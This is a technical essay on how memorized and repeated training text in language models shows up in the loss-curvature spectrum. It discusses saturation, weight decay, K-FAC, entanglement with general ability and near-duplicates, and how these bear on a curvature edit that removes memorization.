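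In the earlier example, a passage needed 4,000 copies among a million examples to match a shared direction with an aggregate curvature of 0.2. The shared direction keeps that curvature if the model stays uncertain about the text behind it, but the passage's curvature can never get much above 1/*t*. Once *t* exceeds about 5, then, no number of copies is enough for the passage to match the shared direction.

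Under squared loss, learning a text well does not reduce the curvature it adds. If the weight *w* approaches a target of 1 with the loss ½(1 − *w*)², the second derivative is 1 at every stage. The aggregate curvature of *s* copies is therefore *s* even after the fit is perfect, and 56 times as many copies add 56 times the curvature.

### Weight decay, interference and Adam

In the toy model the weight grows forever. Real training usually includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero with a force proportional to its size. With decay of strength *c*, the weight settles where the two forces balance:

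*s*(1 − *p*) = *cw*

Multiplying both sides by *p* shows that the aggregate curvature settles at *pcw*, which is close to *cw* for a well-learned text. The weight *w* grows only with the logarithm of the copy count. When *s* is 100 times *c*, *w* is about 3.4 and the curvature is about 3.2*c*. With a hundred times as many copies, *w* is about 7.2 and the curvature is about 7.2*c*, slightly more than double.

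Granziol's experiments support the claim that weight decay keeps curvature from falling. In logistic regression on the MNIST handwritten digits, trained for 1,000 epochs, the largest eigenvalue was 12.26 without decay, 14.17 with a decay of 0.0001 and 15.84 with 0.0005. The average eigenvalue also rose. Merullo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay usually widened the gap between memorized and ordinary images in their vision models. Neither experiment varied the number of copies, so the logarithm remains untested.

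Other training data can also hold the weight back, as Eichin and colleagues found for repeated sequences. Suppose other text pushes against the memorized solution with a constant strength *f*. The weight then settles where *s*(1 − *p*) = *f*, and the copies contribute curvature *pf*. With *f* = 0.001, raising the share *s* from 1% to 10% moves *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 and the curvature from 0.0009 to 0.00099. The copies' curvature would depend mostly on how strongly other text interferes and very little on how many copies there are. This calculation leaves out the curvature that the other text adds along the same weight, which could be much larger.

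But the near-exact cancellation depends on plain gradient descent, and most language models train with Adam. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the extreme case, every weight moves at the same speed however large its gradient. The model's certainty about every repeated text then grows at the same rate, and the curvature of those texts stays proportional to the number of copies, *m*, although it shrinks exponentially with training time. If a text is rare enough that Adam's record of past gradients fades between copies, each copy instead moves the weight by a roughly fixed amount. Certainty then grows so fast with *m* that extra copies eventually lower the aggregate curvature. Adam lies between these cases, so saturation under Adam need not produce a plateau.

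### Flat directions that still matter

Saturation also raises a problem for the dilution argument, which assumes that the loss on each memorized example curves sharply. If the model is nearly certain of a passage, the loss on that passage has almost no curvature, so the passage's direction can rank low even without averaging over other data. This could account for some of the memorized text that Merullo and colleagues found in low-curvature directions.

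The model's prediction of the passage can still depend entirely on the passage's direction. In the toy example at *w* = 5, *p* is 0.993 and the curvature per copy is only 0.0066. Setting the weight to zero returns the model to guessing and raises the loss on the example by 0.69. The slope and curvature at *w* = 5 predict a rise of only 0.12, because they give a reliable estimate only for small changes, and setting the weight to zero is a large one. A curvature edit that discards flat directions would therefore delete this text.

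Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found this problem in elastic weight consolidation, which trains a network on one task after another and penalizes changes to weights that had high values in the Fisher matrix on earlier tasks. They showed that when the network is confident and correct, the gradients vanish and the weights that produce the right answer get very low Fisher values, so the method fails to protect them. To fix this, they reverse the signs of the scores when computing the Fisher values, which makes confident predictions count heavily. This substantially reduced forgetting compared with the original method.

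Liu and Chang's calculation uses the true labels, which makes saturation stronger. The squared gradient for the right answer is then (1 − *p*)², or 0.0001 at *p* = 0.99. Merullo and colleagues instead sample labels from the model, which gives 0.0099, about a hundred times as much. Saturation should therefore be milder in their curvature measurements, but both values go to zero as *p* approaches 1.

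### Activations and gradients in K-FAC

The main reply to the saturation argument is that the curvature edit ranks directions by K-FAC, not by the exact Fisher matrix. When the model becomes sure of the next token in a passage, the passage adds less to the gradient matrix *G*. Its activations need not get smaller, however, so every copy in the reference data still adds its full amount to the activation matrix *A*.

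The consequences follow from the definition of K-FAC, though no experiment appears to have measured them. Suppose an input pattern *v* is active only on the copies of one passage, which fill a share *s* of all positions. Its eigenvalue in *A* is proportional to *s*. If the output pattern *u* receives gradient only from the same copies, its eigenvalue in *G* is *sh*, which levels off near 1/*t*. The K-FAC score is then about *s*/*t*, which keeps growing in proportion to *m* after the exact curvature has leveled off.

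That growth starts from a small value because *s* is a small fraction. K-FAC also squares the share of a shared direction, so it moves the passage up relative to that direction only if the passage makes up more of the data than the shared pattern does, which few passages do.

K-FAC distorts the ranking far more when other text also sends gradient through *u*. Suppose the copies fill 1% of positions and each contributes a squared gradient of only 0.0001, while other text keeps the average squared gradient along *u* at 0.2. The exact curvature of the pair is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one millionth. K-FAC gives 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, which is 2,000 times as much, because it combines the passage's activations with gradients from elsewhere in the data. A share of 1% is unrealistically high, but the factor of 2,000 does not depend on it. It seems more realistic that many texts in a network use the same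 output patterns, and in that case K-FAC could rank well-learned repeated text much higher than the exact Fisher matrix would.

Merullo and colleagues estimate *G* using labels drawn from the model, which adds noise. At *p* = 0.999, a drawn label is wrong once in a thousand draws, and that one draw supplies nearly all of the expected squared gradient. If a passage contributes 100 such tokens to the reference data, the chance that any of their drawn labels is wrong is only about one in ten. The passage therefore usually looks even flatter than it is, and occasionally much sharper.

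The split between *A* and *G* also helps interpret the activation measurements, which Merullo and colleagues took along the eigenvectors of *A*. For a given output pattern, K-FAC ranks input directions by their eigenvalues in *A* alone. Saturation works through the gradients, so it cannot easily explain why memorized text activated the low-curvature directions more strongly. Rarity can explain this, because an input pattern that few positions activate has a small eigenvalue in *A*. Dilution therefore probably accounts for at least part of the low ranking of memorized text. Heavily repeated sequences could still be an exception, because the copy counts in the test set are unknown.

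### Evidence from single images

Two recent studies of diffusion models are relevant to how memorizing one example relates to curvature or repetition. Neither measures curvature in the weights, and both train their models with squared error, which lacks the factor *p*(1 − *p*).

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured input curvature, which is how the loss curves as an image's pixels change. They trained models on small sets of ImageNet pictures and on celebrity portraits. The average curvature over the training images rose as the models began to reproduce them. It diverged from the average over images outside the training set at about the point where copying accelerated.

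The relation did not hold for individual images. Once a portrait model had heavily memorized its training set, it reproduced every training image, but some much more often than others, and an image's curvature did not predict how often. Sule and colleagues call this frequency the copy count, meaning the number of copies among 10,000 generated images, not in the training data. Their result is a reason not to infer how strongly a model favours one example from that example's curvature, but it does not directly show whether training copies raise or lower curvature.

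López Amado and colleagues did vary the number of training copies, and their score for how stably the model returns an image barely rose beyond 8 copies. This fits the score's logarithmic dependence on an image's share, though it also resembles the plateau in the toy derivation. Even for an ideal model that has stored its training set exactly, the score rose by a factor of only about 1.8 between 8 and 800 copies.

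The duplicated images had a substantial effect on the model despite the plateau. Of 50,000 images it generated, 16,605 were copies of the 64 duplicated images. In a second experiment on a smaller training set, doubling an image's distance from the other images raised the score by a factor of 4.25, compared with 1.49 for doubling the number of copies.

A measure of memorization can thus level off with repetition even when the loss has no saturation. If curvature in a language model stopped rising after a certain number of copies, that alone would not establish saturation as the cause. Researchers would also have to separate the two factors, as Cohen and colleagues did over training time, and show that *p*(1 − *p*) falls as copies accumulate while the slopes of the scores do not.

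## The case that repeated natural text shares weights with general language ability

Both arguments so far assume that a memorized passage has its own direction, which may be wrong for ordinary prose. A children's story consists of common words in common constructions, so a model that already predicts such stories fairly well may memorize one by adjusting weights that it uses for all of them. Other stories would then have given those weights high aggregate curvature before the model saw a second copy. Researchers use the term entanglement when the same weights hold memorized text and support general language ability.

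If other text contributes an average curvature *b* along the passage's direction, the aggregate curvature there is about *b* + *mh*/*N*. In the earlier example with a million training examples, a hundred copies of a passage that relies on the shared direction raise the curvature only from 0.2 to 0.205. If the passage has a private direction, *b* is near zero, so a hundred copies produce about a hundred times the curvature of one. Entangled text would therefore rank high from the start, and its rank would depend on how closely it resembles other text and change little as copies accumulate.

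### Stories and random strings repeated equally often

In the main experiment, from *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a network of about 344 million parameters, similar to GPT-2 Medium, on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. In one condition, they picked 100 stories at random and repeated each 128 times. In the other, they attached a string of random tokens (a canary) to each of 100 stories and repeated the result 128 times. Both conditions also included 20,000 stories that appeared once.

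The researchers then tried to delete the memorized text from the trained models by finding the neurons responsible and switching them off. They used two methods to find them:

- Pruning learns a mask over the neurons, with a penalty that keeps the mask sparse.
- Integrated gradients estimates each neuron's contribution to a prediction by scaling its activation up from zero in small steps and adding up the gradients.

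With each method, they ranked the neurons in every layer and removed a chosen fraction. They measured forgetting by how much the loss rose on the repeated text, and general damage by how much it rose on unseen stories.

Pruning removed some memorized text in both conditions but damaged the model, more so for repeated stories than for canaries. Integrated gradients did less damage overall, and its results differed more sharply between the conditions. It removed canaries very effectively, but it was less effective on repeated stories and harmed the model more when applied to them. Both kinds of text had 128 copies, so the difference must come from the kind of text.

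The forgetting scores probably exaggerate the contrast. A model can only guess at a random canary it has never seen, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss is about 10.8 per token. It predicts an unseen story much better, so completely forgetting a story raises the loss much less than completely forgetting a canary. The greater damage to general ability is better evidence for entanglement because it doesn't have this problem.

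The repetition was also extreme, with each repeated story making up 128 of 32,800 sequences, or about 0.4% of the data. In the earlier example, the passage matched the curvature of the shared direction at that same share. By the copy-count argument, the canaries could also have reached high-curvature directions. If they did, high curvature alone does not make a text hard to remove.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that the losses on repeated and unseen stories fell together during training. They contrast this with training on wrong labels, where memorization happens in a separate phase. Eichin and colleagues saw similar timing in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. When its score on a grammar test first leveled off, around step 10,000, the model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences correctly. Timing is weak evidence for shared weights because separate sets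 of weights could learn at the same time and produce the same curves.

### The theorem on gradient flow

Ghosal and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified network, training does not end with the memorized example in separate storage. The network has two linear layers and trains with squared loss, so it amounts to a single matrix *W*. Each input has a general part and an identifying part. Let *W*\* be the smallest matrix that fits all the examples seen once, where size means the sum of squared entries, and let Δ be the error that *W*\* makes on the memorized example. The theorem assumes that:

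- *W*\* reads only the general parts of inputs, has rank *k* greater than 2 and has singular values below 1/(2*k*);
- the memorized example's identifying part has length 1 and is perpendicular to everyone else's;
- Δ is longer than 1 and perpendicular to every output that *W*\* can produce;
- training starts with the second layer at zero and the first layer proportional to a matrix with orthonormal rows.

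The proof compares the sizes of two solutions.

1. From this starting point, gradient flow ends at the smallest matrix that fits all the data, by a known result on two-layer linear networks.
2. Separate storage adds one component to *W*\* that reads only the identifying part. This increases the squared size by ‖Δ‖².
3. Entangled storage spreads the change over the *k* components of *W*\* and one new one. This increases the squared size by at most 2‖Δ‖²/*k*.
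4. Since *k* is greater than 2, separate storage is not the smallest solution, and gradient flow does not end there.

For example, with *k* = 10 and ‖Δ‖ = 2, separate storage adds 4 and entangled storage adds at most 0.8. Many small changes add less in total than one large change because the amount added grows with the square of the change's size.

The proof assumes that an entangled solution fits the data, which may not be true. If the examples seen once have no identifying parts and their general parts span every general direction, they determine what the network does with every general part, and the smallest solution is the separate one. The theorem therefore applies only where ordinary data does not fully determine what the network does with general features. Its assumptions also do not distinguish a story from a canary, so explaining the experiment requires the further assumption that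 a canary has little general content for the network to reuse.

This setup has two further consequences that are not among the published results. The first supports the view that the copy count matters little. The smallest matrix that fits the data depends on which examples the data contains, not on how often each occurs, so 128 copies of an example give the same matrix as one.

The second consequence counts against high curvature. Both *W*\* and the final matrix fit every example seen once, so their difference *D* does not change the outputs on those examples. With squared loss, the curvature along *D* is the average of ‖*Dx*‖² over the inputs *x*. The examples seen once add nothing to this average, and the *m* copies of the memorized example add *m*‖Δ‖²/*N*, which is the dilution formula again. A network can therefore reuse general features to memorize a text and still store it along a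 direction where other training data adds no curvature. Language models never fit ordinary text exactly, so their shared weights may well have curvature from other text, but that does not follow from the theorem.

### Neurons and directions

The experiment is only indirect evidence about curvature, because Ghosal and colleagues located neurons and did not measure the curvature spectrum. *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, a related paper, also describes the result in terms of neurons, which isolate memorized sequences only if the sequences are highly atypical.

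Memorized text and general language ability can use the same neurons and still be separable by direction. Suppose a grammatical rule activates two neurons in the pattern (1, 1), while a memorized story activates them in the pattern (1, −1). Switching off either neuron damages both the rule and the story, but removing the direction (1, −1) deletes only the story. The curvature edit removes directions, so it might succeed where removing neurons fails.

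The ease of removing canaries also doesn't show that each has its own direction, because the researchers measured general damage on ordinary stories, which would not reveal weights that canaries share with one another. Such sharing is plausible. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on random binary sequences and found that models that had memorized many of them learned new ones faster. They conclude that the models acquire reusable mechanisms for storing and retrieving memories. Even random text may therefore depend partly on shared weights, although not the ones that support grammar.

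Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether a different training method could keep repeated stories separate. They first let repeated text update only certain neurons and other text update only the rest. The model learned more slowly, and removing the neurons reserved for repeated text still hurt its predictions, more so as training went on, because the other neurons had come to depend on the removed ones.

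Their second method, MemSinks, let every sequence train 70% of the feed-forward neurons. The other 30% formed a pool, from which each sequence activated its own fixed subset. When the researchers removed the pool after training, the model predicted unseen stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained mostly on web text, the method closed at least half the gap between the losses on repeated and unseen stories.

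A model can evidently learn a repeated story without storing most of its exact wording in general weights. Entanglement therefore results at least partly from ordinary training, and its extent in a given model has to be measured.

### Evidence from other models

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* reports on Pythia models whose continued training data included 100 recent web passages and shuffled versions of them. The models usually memorized longer stretches of the originals. After a single exposure in a batch of 128 sequences, a 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce about 12 tokens of an original passage and 5 of a shuffled one. Together with the removal experiments, this suggests that natural text is easier to memorize than shuffled text but harder to remove.

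The same work compared a 160-million-parameter model that had memorized passages with a control model that had never seen them. The control correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens, so those tokens needed no special storage. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal activations from the first model into the control, which sometimes made it produce the next memorized token. In most layers, more than half of these successful transplants still worked when the control's own weights did that layer's computation. In a few early layers the figure was only about 30%, so those layers probably hold more of the memorized information. The transplants worked for only one or two tokens at a time, so they show that recall uses machinery the two models share, but not that general weights contain the passage.

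Eichin and colleagues measured interference for repeated memorized sequences but not for rare ones, and this may be the closest link to curvature. If other text consistently pushes the weights along a sequence's direction, that text's squared gradients along the direction cannot average to zero, so it probably adds curvature there too, though how much is unknown.

This difference between repeated and rare sequences could arise because copies cause the sharing, or because of selection. If other data keeps disturbing the weights that hold a text, the text needs many copies to stay memorized, and the rare texts that remain memorized are the ones that happened to escape interference. Sequences with more than five copies that the model had not memorized showed little interference on average, so repetition alone does not produce interference.

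In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) tracked memorization over several epochs on mixtures of datasets. The models memorized the datasets in distinct bursts and in a consistent order, which suggests that each dataset has its own underlying patterns. Easily learned patterns tended to help on unseen data, while more complex ones did not. If that extends to web text, predictable prose should share more weights with general language ability than irregular text with the same number of copies.

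Panwar and colleagues also found that larger models may take longer than smaller ones to memorize data with weak patterns or none. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for random binary sequences, so it is unclear how storage of unpatterned text changes with model size.

### Why the curvature edit might still stop recitation

Removing low-curvature components can stop a model from reciting most memorized text, which is puzzling if repeated prose lies partly in high-curvature directions. One possible explanation is that a model recites text by predicting each token from the earlier ones, so the edit needs to change only one token to interrupt the recitation.

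Suppose the edited model, given the correct text up to each point, predicts 47 of a passage's 48 tokens with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.2. If some other token is more probable there, greedy decoding picks it and the model continues with a different text. The passage then fails the exact-match test and, if the error comes early, the looser test as well. Yet its average loss is only about 0.04 per token, compared with about 2.9 for ordinary text at a perplexity of 19, so the model would still retain almost everything it had memorized of the passage.

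Eichin and colleagues found that setting a tiny fraction of the parameters to zero, most of them in attention layers, stopped Pythia models from reciting the sampled sequences and had little effect on other text. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. That head probably does something needed to recite any of the sequences, rather than storing them all, so stopping recitation with an intervention gives little evidence of where the text is stored.

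Merullo and colleagues report some evidence that their edit does not remove all memorized text. The edited model matched the original for 6.6 tokens on average, and for 13.3 when they shifted the start or end of the prompt. Some of this increase may come from the scoring, because the original version of the test takes the longest match over many shifted prompts. The researchers do not claim to have removed memories fully, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

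The text may also depend on both parts of the spectrum. Merullo and colleagues found that activations for memorized and ordinary text differed in degree, without separating cleanly. A passage could rely on general weights for its grammar and predictable words, and on low-curvature weights for the few choices that distinguish it from similar passages. Deleting the low-curvature weights would then leave the model producing fluent text that departs from the original.

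The edit also harms general performance, as one would expect from entanglement. The rise in perplexity equals about 0.18 in loss per token, and scores on arithmetic-heavy tests fell to between 66% and 74% of their original level. But deleting weights can do damage whether or not they hold memorized text. Applying the same edit to a model trained without the repeated passages would show how much of the damage is related to memorization.

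Model size could explain some of the remaining conflict. Eichin and colleagues found that interference from other data weakens in larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model that Merullo and colleagues edited may therefore keep repeated text more separate than the much smaller network that Ghosal and colleagues trained.

It would help to decide between these explanations if researchers measured the edited model's loss on each token of a passage, given the correct preceding text. If the edit breaks a link, a few tokens should become much less likely while the rest stay easy to predict. If it removes the passage, the loss should rise throughout to about the level of similar unseen text. To test the resemblance view, researchers would have to insert prose and random strings into the training data, repeat each the same number of times, and measure where each falls in the curvature spectrum.

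### Whether a much-quoted verse counts as memorized

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studied memorization in small networks trained on synthetic data. Networks trained on few examples had hidden-layer directions for individual examples, while those trained on many had directions for the general features of the data. Adam Jermyn extended the experiment by repeating some examples and found both kinds of direction in the same network. The examples were random combinations of features with little overlap, so they resemble canaries more than prose.

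The paper prompted a dispute about what counts as memorization in language models. The most repeated training text is often text that people quote, such as a Bible verse. Some researchers use the word "memorization" neutrally for any long passage that a model recites verbatim when given the opening words. They think a good language model should be able to recite the Bible, Shakespeare and the US constitution. The simplest mechanism they imagine is a feature that responds to one exact run of tokens and predicts one specific next token.

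Others regard the verse as a real feature of the data. So many documents quote it that any new sample of text is fairly likely to contain it, just as it will contain common pairs of words. They reserve "memorization" for what a model learns from accidents of its training set, such as a string that occurs in a single document and would almost never appear in another sample. One drawback of this view is that it also counts spam copied across thousands of websites as a real feature.

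A counterfactual definition of memorization measures how much worse a model predicts a text when the training data leaves that text out, so it doesn't require deciding what counts as a real feature. Sule and colleagues use a version of it for individual images. For a verse, the result depends on which documents one removes. Removing one document that quotes the verse changes little, but removing all of them may change a great deal. Removing every document on the same subject would measure generalization instead.

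These definitions lead to different readings of the same curvature result. Suppose a verse lies in high-curvature directions and survives the curvature edit. By the verbatim test that Merullo and colleagues use, the edit has failed to remove memorized text, but someone who regards the verse as a real feature would say the edit correctly kept it.

Comparing a licence header with a verse that has the same number of copies could separate the effect of resemblance to other text from the effect of repetition. The header nearly always appears at the top of a file, whereas the verse appears in sermons, novels and essays, and the model has to recognize it in all of them. If resemblance matters more than the number of copies, the verse should share more weights with general language ability than the header does.

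## Whether near-duplicates count as copies

Much of the repeated text on the web varies a little from copy to copy. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) gives the example of Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which follow one template and differ mainly in the name of the commune and a few of its attributes. The derivations so far treated two texts as either identical or unrelated. Near-duplicates are in between, and their shared wording and differences can end up in different parts of the curvature spectrum.

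### Shared wording and distinguishing details

Suppose *m* of the *N* examples in a dataset are near-duplicates. To keep the algebra short, let a single gradient *g*ᵢ represent each text, so that its Fisher matrix is *g*ᵢ*g*ᵢᵀ. Every gradient has squared length *h*, and any two have cosine *r*, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

1. The near-duplicates contribute (1/*N*) Σ *g*ᵢ*g*ᵢᵀ to the aggregate Fisher matrix. Apart from zeros, its eigenvalues are those of the *m* × *m* table of dot products between the gradients, divided by *N*.
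2. This table has *h* on the diagonal and *rh* everywhere else.
3. The sum of all the gradients gives the shared direction. Each row of the table adds up to *h* + (*m* − 1)*rh*, so the curvature along the shared direction is (*h*/*N*)(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).
4. The other *m* − 1 directions are contrasts between the texts, such as one gradient minus another. The curvature along each is (*h*/*N*)(1 − *r*).

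Setting *r* to 1 gives the earlier result for exact copies, *mh*/*N*. For 100 texts with *r* = 0.5, the shared direction has a curvature of 50.5*h*/*N* and each of the 99 distinguishing directions has 0.5*h*/*N*. The total is 100*h*/*N*, the same as for 100 exact copies or 100 unrelated texts, so the overlap only changes how the curvature is distributed across these directions.

The common template should therefore rise in the spectrum while the details stay low. The details should even rank below a text that occurs once and resembles nothing else, because that text has a curvature of *h*/*N* along its own direction. The template needs more copies to stand out than an exactly duplicated text does. In the earlier example with 10,000 background vectors in 400 dimensions, a text stood out after 6 exact copies. With *r* = 0.5, the template would need about a dozen near-duplicates.

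Near-duplicates may also affect memorization and curvature to different degrees. A small training step on one text lowers the loss on another in proportion to *r*, but the first text adds curvature along the second's gradient in proportion to *r*². At *r* = 0.5, a near-duplicate lowers the loss on a given text half as much as an exact copy would and adds a quarter as much curvature along that text's gradient.

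The value of *r* depends on more than the fraction of words that two texts share. Changing one word alters the activations at later positions, so the same sentence can produce different gradients in two letters. The value can also vary within a text. Merullo and colleagues collected gradients position by position, and at that level the fixed wording of a form letter might have *r* near 1 while the details that change have *r* near 0. The letters would then behave like exact copies with some one-off text in between.

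### Where the texts disagree

The derivation holds *h* fixed, but an example's curvature falls as the model becomes certain of it. The model can become certain of nearly every token in exact copies but not in near-duplicates with conflicting continuations, so these near-duplicates may gain more curvature than exact copies.

In the earlier toy model, a text with share *s* = *m*/*N* had one weight that set the probability of the right token. Suppose now that a fraction *q* of the texts continue with one token and the rest with another, and that nothing earlier in the text indicates which will come. The best the model can do is to predict the first token with probability *q*, and training settles there. The aggregate curvature is then

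*sq*(1 − *q*)

When near-duplicates continue differently, their aggregate curvature stays proportional to *m* however long training lasts. At *st* = 152, exact copies have an aggregate curvature of 1.01/*t*. If half the texts continue differently, it is 38/*t*, the value exact copies would have if *h* had never fallen. When there are many copies, a small minority of conflicting texts is enough to keep the curvature well above that of exact copies. With 1% of the texts continuing differently and *st* = 1,520, it is about 15/*t*, compared with about 1/*t* for exact copies.

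The Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model, so the contribution at any position depends on the preceding text, not on the token that actually follows. Two letters that are identical up to the name therefore contribute the same curvature where the name begins, even if the names differ.

Suppose a licence and a form letter each have 100 tokens and the same number of copies, with *st* = 152 and a separate weight for every token. If the model can learn every token of the licence, its total curvature is about 101/*t*. The letter has ten slots, each filled by one of two equally common names. The slots contribute 380/*t* and the other 90 tokens about 91/*t*, so the letter has more than four times the curvature of the licence, although less of its text repeats.

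Most of that curvature comes from the slots, along directions that shift probability from one name to another. It would help preserve the fixed wording only if the weights that recognize the letter also affect the predictions in the slots. This is a conjecture, but it seems plausible because the model has to recognize the letter to predict that a name comes next. If it holds, removing low-curvature directions would leave a model that still writes the letter and puts a name in the right place, but no longer matches each name to its letter.

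Earlier text can also resolve a conflict. A letter that opens with the recipient's address gives the model the name before the greeting, so the greeting is easy to predict. Uncertainty remains mainly at the first point where the letters diverge.

### Duplicated images with different labels

Garg and colleagues found a similar conflict in photographs. They deliberately overfitted image classifiers and ranked the training images by input curvature, averaged over epochs. Without weight decay, 36 of the 60 highest-ranked images in CIFAR-100 and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet belonged to duplicated pairs with different labels. One picture appeared under both "girl" and "baby".

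Many other duplicates, whose labels agreed, did not rank near the top. Repetition alone was evidently not enough to rank an image highly, as one would expect if conflicting labels prevent saturation. The conflicting pairs stood out even though the score also averages in the early epochs, when the network was still uncertain about most images.

However, conflicting labels could raise input curvature in two ways. If the two images are identical, the network has to divide its probability between the labels and remains uncertain, as in the toy model. If they differ by a few pixels, the network can fit both labels by changing its answer over a very small distance, which makes the loss curve sharply as the image changes. The second explanation is about the input, so it may not apply to curvature in the weights.

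Weight decay also made a large difference, leaving only a few of the duplicated pairs among the highest in curvature. Garg and colleagues attribute this to regularization discouraging the network from memorizing the pairs. Language models usually train with weight decay, so conflicting text may stand out less than these images did. The evidence also covers only pairs, so it does not show whether curvature keeps growing with the number of copies.

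### How much a near-duplicate adds to memorization

Shilov and colleagues measured how much a near-duplicate contributes to memorization, as a fraction of what an exact copy contributes. They generated passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them into public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared in ten versions, the original and nine altered ones. They then continued training four small open models on the books for one epoch.

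To measure memorization, the researchers tested how reliably a model's loss on the original passages distinguished the inserted ones from the ones they had held back. They repeated the training with between 1 and 10 exact copies and looked for the number, ν, that gave the same reliability as the ten versions. Each near-duplicate is then worth

ρ = (ν − 1)/9

of an exact copy. The table gives results for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model.

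| Change to each near-duplicate | Worth in exact copies (ρ) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Values for replaced tokens were similar in the other models. Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing 15 tokens at random garbles a passage, yet each version still counted as 0.43 of a copy, more than any of the paraphrases. The paraphrases by GPT-4o also kept the most of the original wording, so statements of one fact in many different wordings may not act like copies at all.

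Rearranging the definition of ρ gives ν = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which has the same form as the curvature of the shared direction, with ρ in place of *r*. If training consists of small steps and the gradients change little, ρ and *r* should be roughly equal. For ρ = 0.65, the ten versions would then count as about 6.9 exact copies for memorization and for curvature along the shared direction, but only 4.8 for curvature along the original passage's own gradient. This is an inference from the toy derivation. Shilov and colleagues measured memorization, but not gradients or curvature.

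They also checked that the effect extends to recitation. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model the first 50 tokens of each passage and scored the similarity of its continuation to the real one from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.34 after ten exact copies, 0.20 when nine of the ten versions had 10 tokens replaced, and 0.11 after a single copy. Even with ten exact copies, the model recited only 5 of the 100 passages perfectly, so these results mostly reflect partial recall.

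The position of the changes made little difference to ρ. In some runs the same positions changed in every version, as in a form letter, and in others the changes were scattered, like typing errors. The two cases could still differ in curvature. When the same positions always change, the versions conflict only there, and the model can learn to predict the rest with certainty. If the changes are scattered, a few versions differ from the rest at any given position, so the whole passage might keep some curvature. Comparing the two cases at equal levels of memorization would help separate the effect of conflict from that of repetition.

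Near-duplicates are common enough to distort copy counts. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a training corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that an average sequence also has about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. They estimated that each of the closer near-duplicates counts as at least 0.6 of an exact copy, so a sequence with 1,000 exact copies would have the effect of at least 3,400.

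The Pile, where Carlini and colleagues counted exact copies, also contains near-duplicates. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of its duplicated sequences have at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced, and 10% have as many near-duplicates as exact duplicates. Some of the memorization that studies attribute to a given number of exact copies therefore probably comes from near-duplicates they did not count.

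Removing near-duplicates from the training data greatly reduces memorization. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports the rate of memorized output when models were prompted with text that had duplicates in the original corpus. The rate was 35.88% for the model trained on all the data, 5.71% after the removal of exact repeats and 3.34% after the removal of near-duplicate documents. But removing near-duplicate documents also removes many exact copies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the near-duplicates.

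Under the counterfactual definition of memorization, which compares models trained with and without a document, having more near-duplicates is associated with lower memorization rather than higher. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the memorization score, among about 38,000 documents that had near-duplicates. The models trained without a document had probably seen other versions of it, so near-duplicates count as copies here too, in that they substitute for the missing document.

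### Templates and details in the edited models' output

If templates have high curvature and details have low curvature, the curvature edit should preserve a template and change its details. Merullo and colleagues published 20 randomly selected continuations of memorized text, 10 each from the 7-billion- and 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. These are too few to test the prediction, but some fit it well.

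The unedited smaller model continued one web page with a notice that the user had "uploaded the maximum number of images". After the edit, the notice read "uploaded the right number of images". In a table of contents for a video course, the edited model kept the layout of titles and running times but changed "settings" to "scheme" and a running time of 4 minutes 31 seconds to 8 minutes 26 seconds.

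A Bible verse in the larger model's output may be an example of near-duplicates with conflicting continuations. The original model recited the King James wording, in which the wedding "was furnished with guests". The edited model wrote that "the wedding hall was filled with guests", which is the New International Version's wording. The edit seems to have moved the model from one translation to the other.

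Other samples fit less well. The larger model still recited the start of another verse, about a merchant who finds a pearl, in its original wording. It also no longer reproduced the template of a Swedish postal address, replacing the box number and city with "Box ID" and "Grant number". The smaller model turned a notice about the HTML tags allowed in comments into a sentence about hosting options.

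One apparent exception may support the prediction. After a prompt about doses of trailing arbutus, a medicinal plant, the edited smaller model still produced the memorized warning about natural products. The warning reads like a template that a health website would repeat for every plant, with the plant's name as the only detail that changes.

The samples that fit also have a simpler explanation. A model that had lost a particular upload notice could still write a plausible one because it was trained on many similar pages, so preserved style is weak evidence that the template survived. Stronger evidence would be fixed wording that the edited model reproduces but that a model trained without the template would not produce. The test set contains no near-identical continuations, so the samples cannot show whether the same words survive across several versions of one template.

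## Does repeated text survive the removal of low-curvature directions?

The curvature edit deletes only low-curvature directions. If repetition moves text up the curvature spectrum, the share of passages that the edited model still recites should therefore rise with the number of copies. If saturation keeps curvature low, that share should level off once the model has learned a passage well, at least where K-FAC closely approximates the exact Fisher matrix. If survival depends on shared weights, ordinary prose should survive more often than random strings with the same number of copies.

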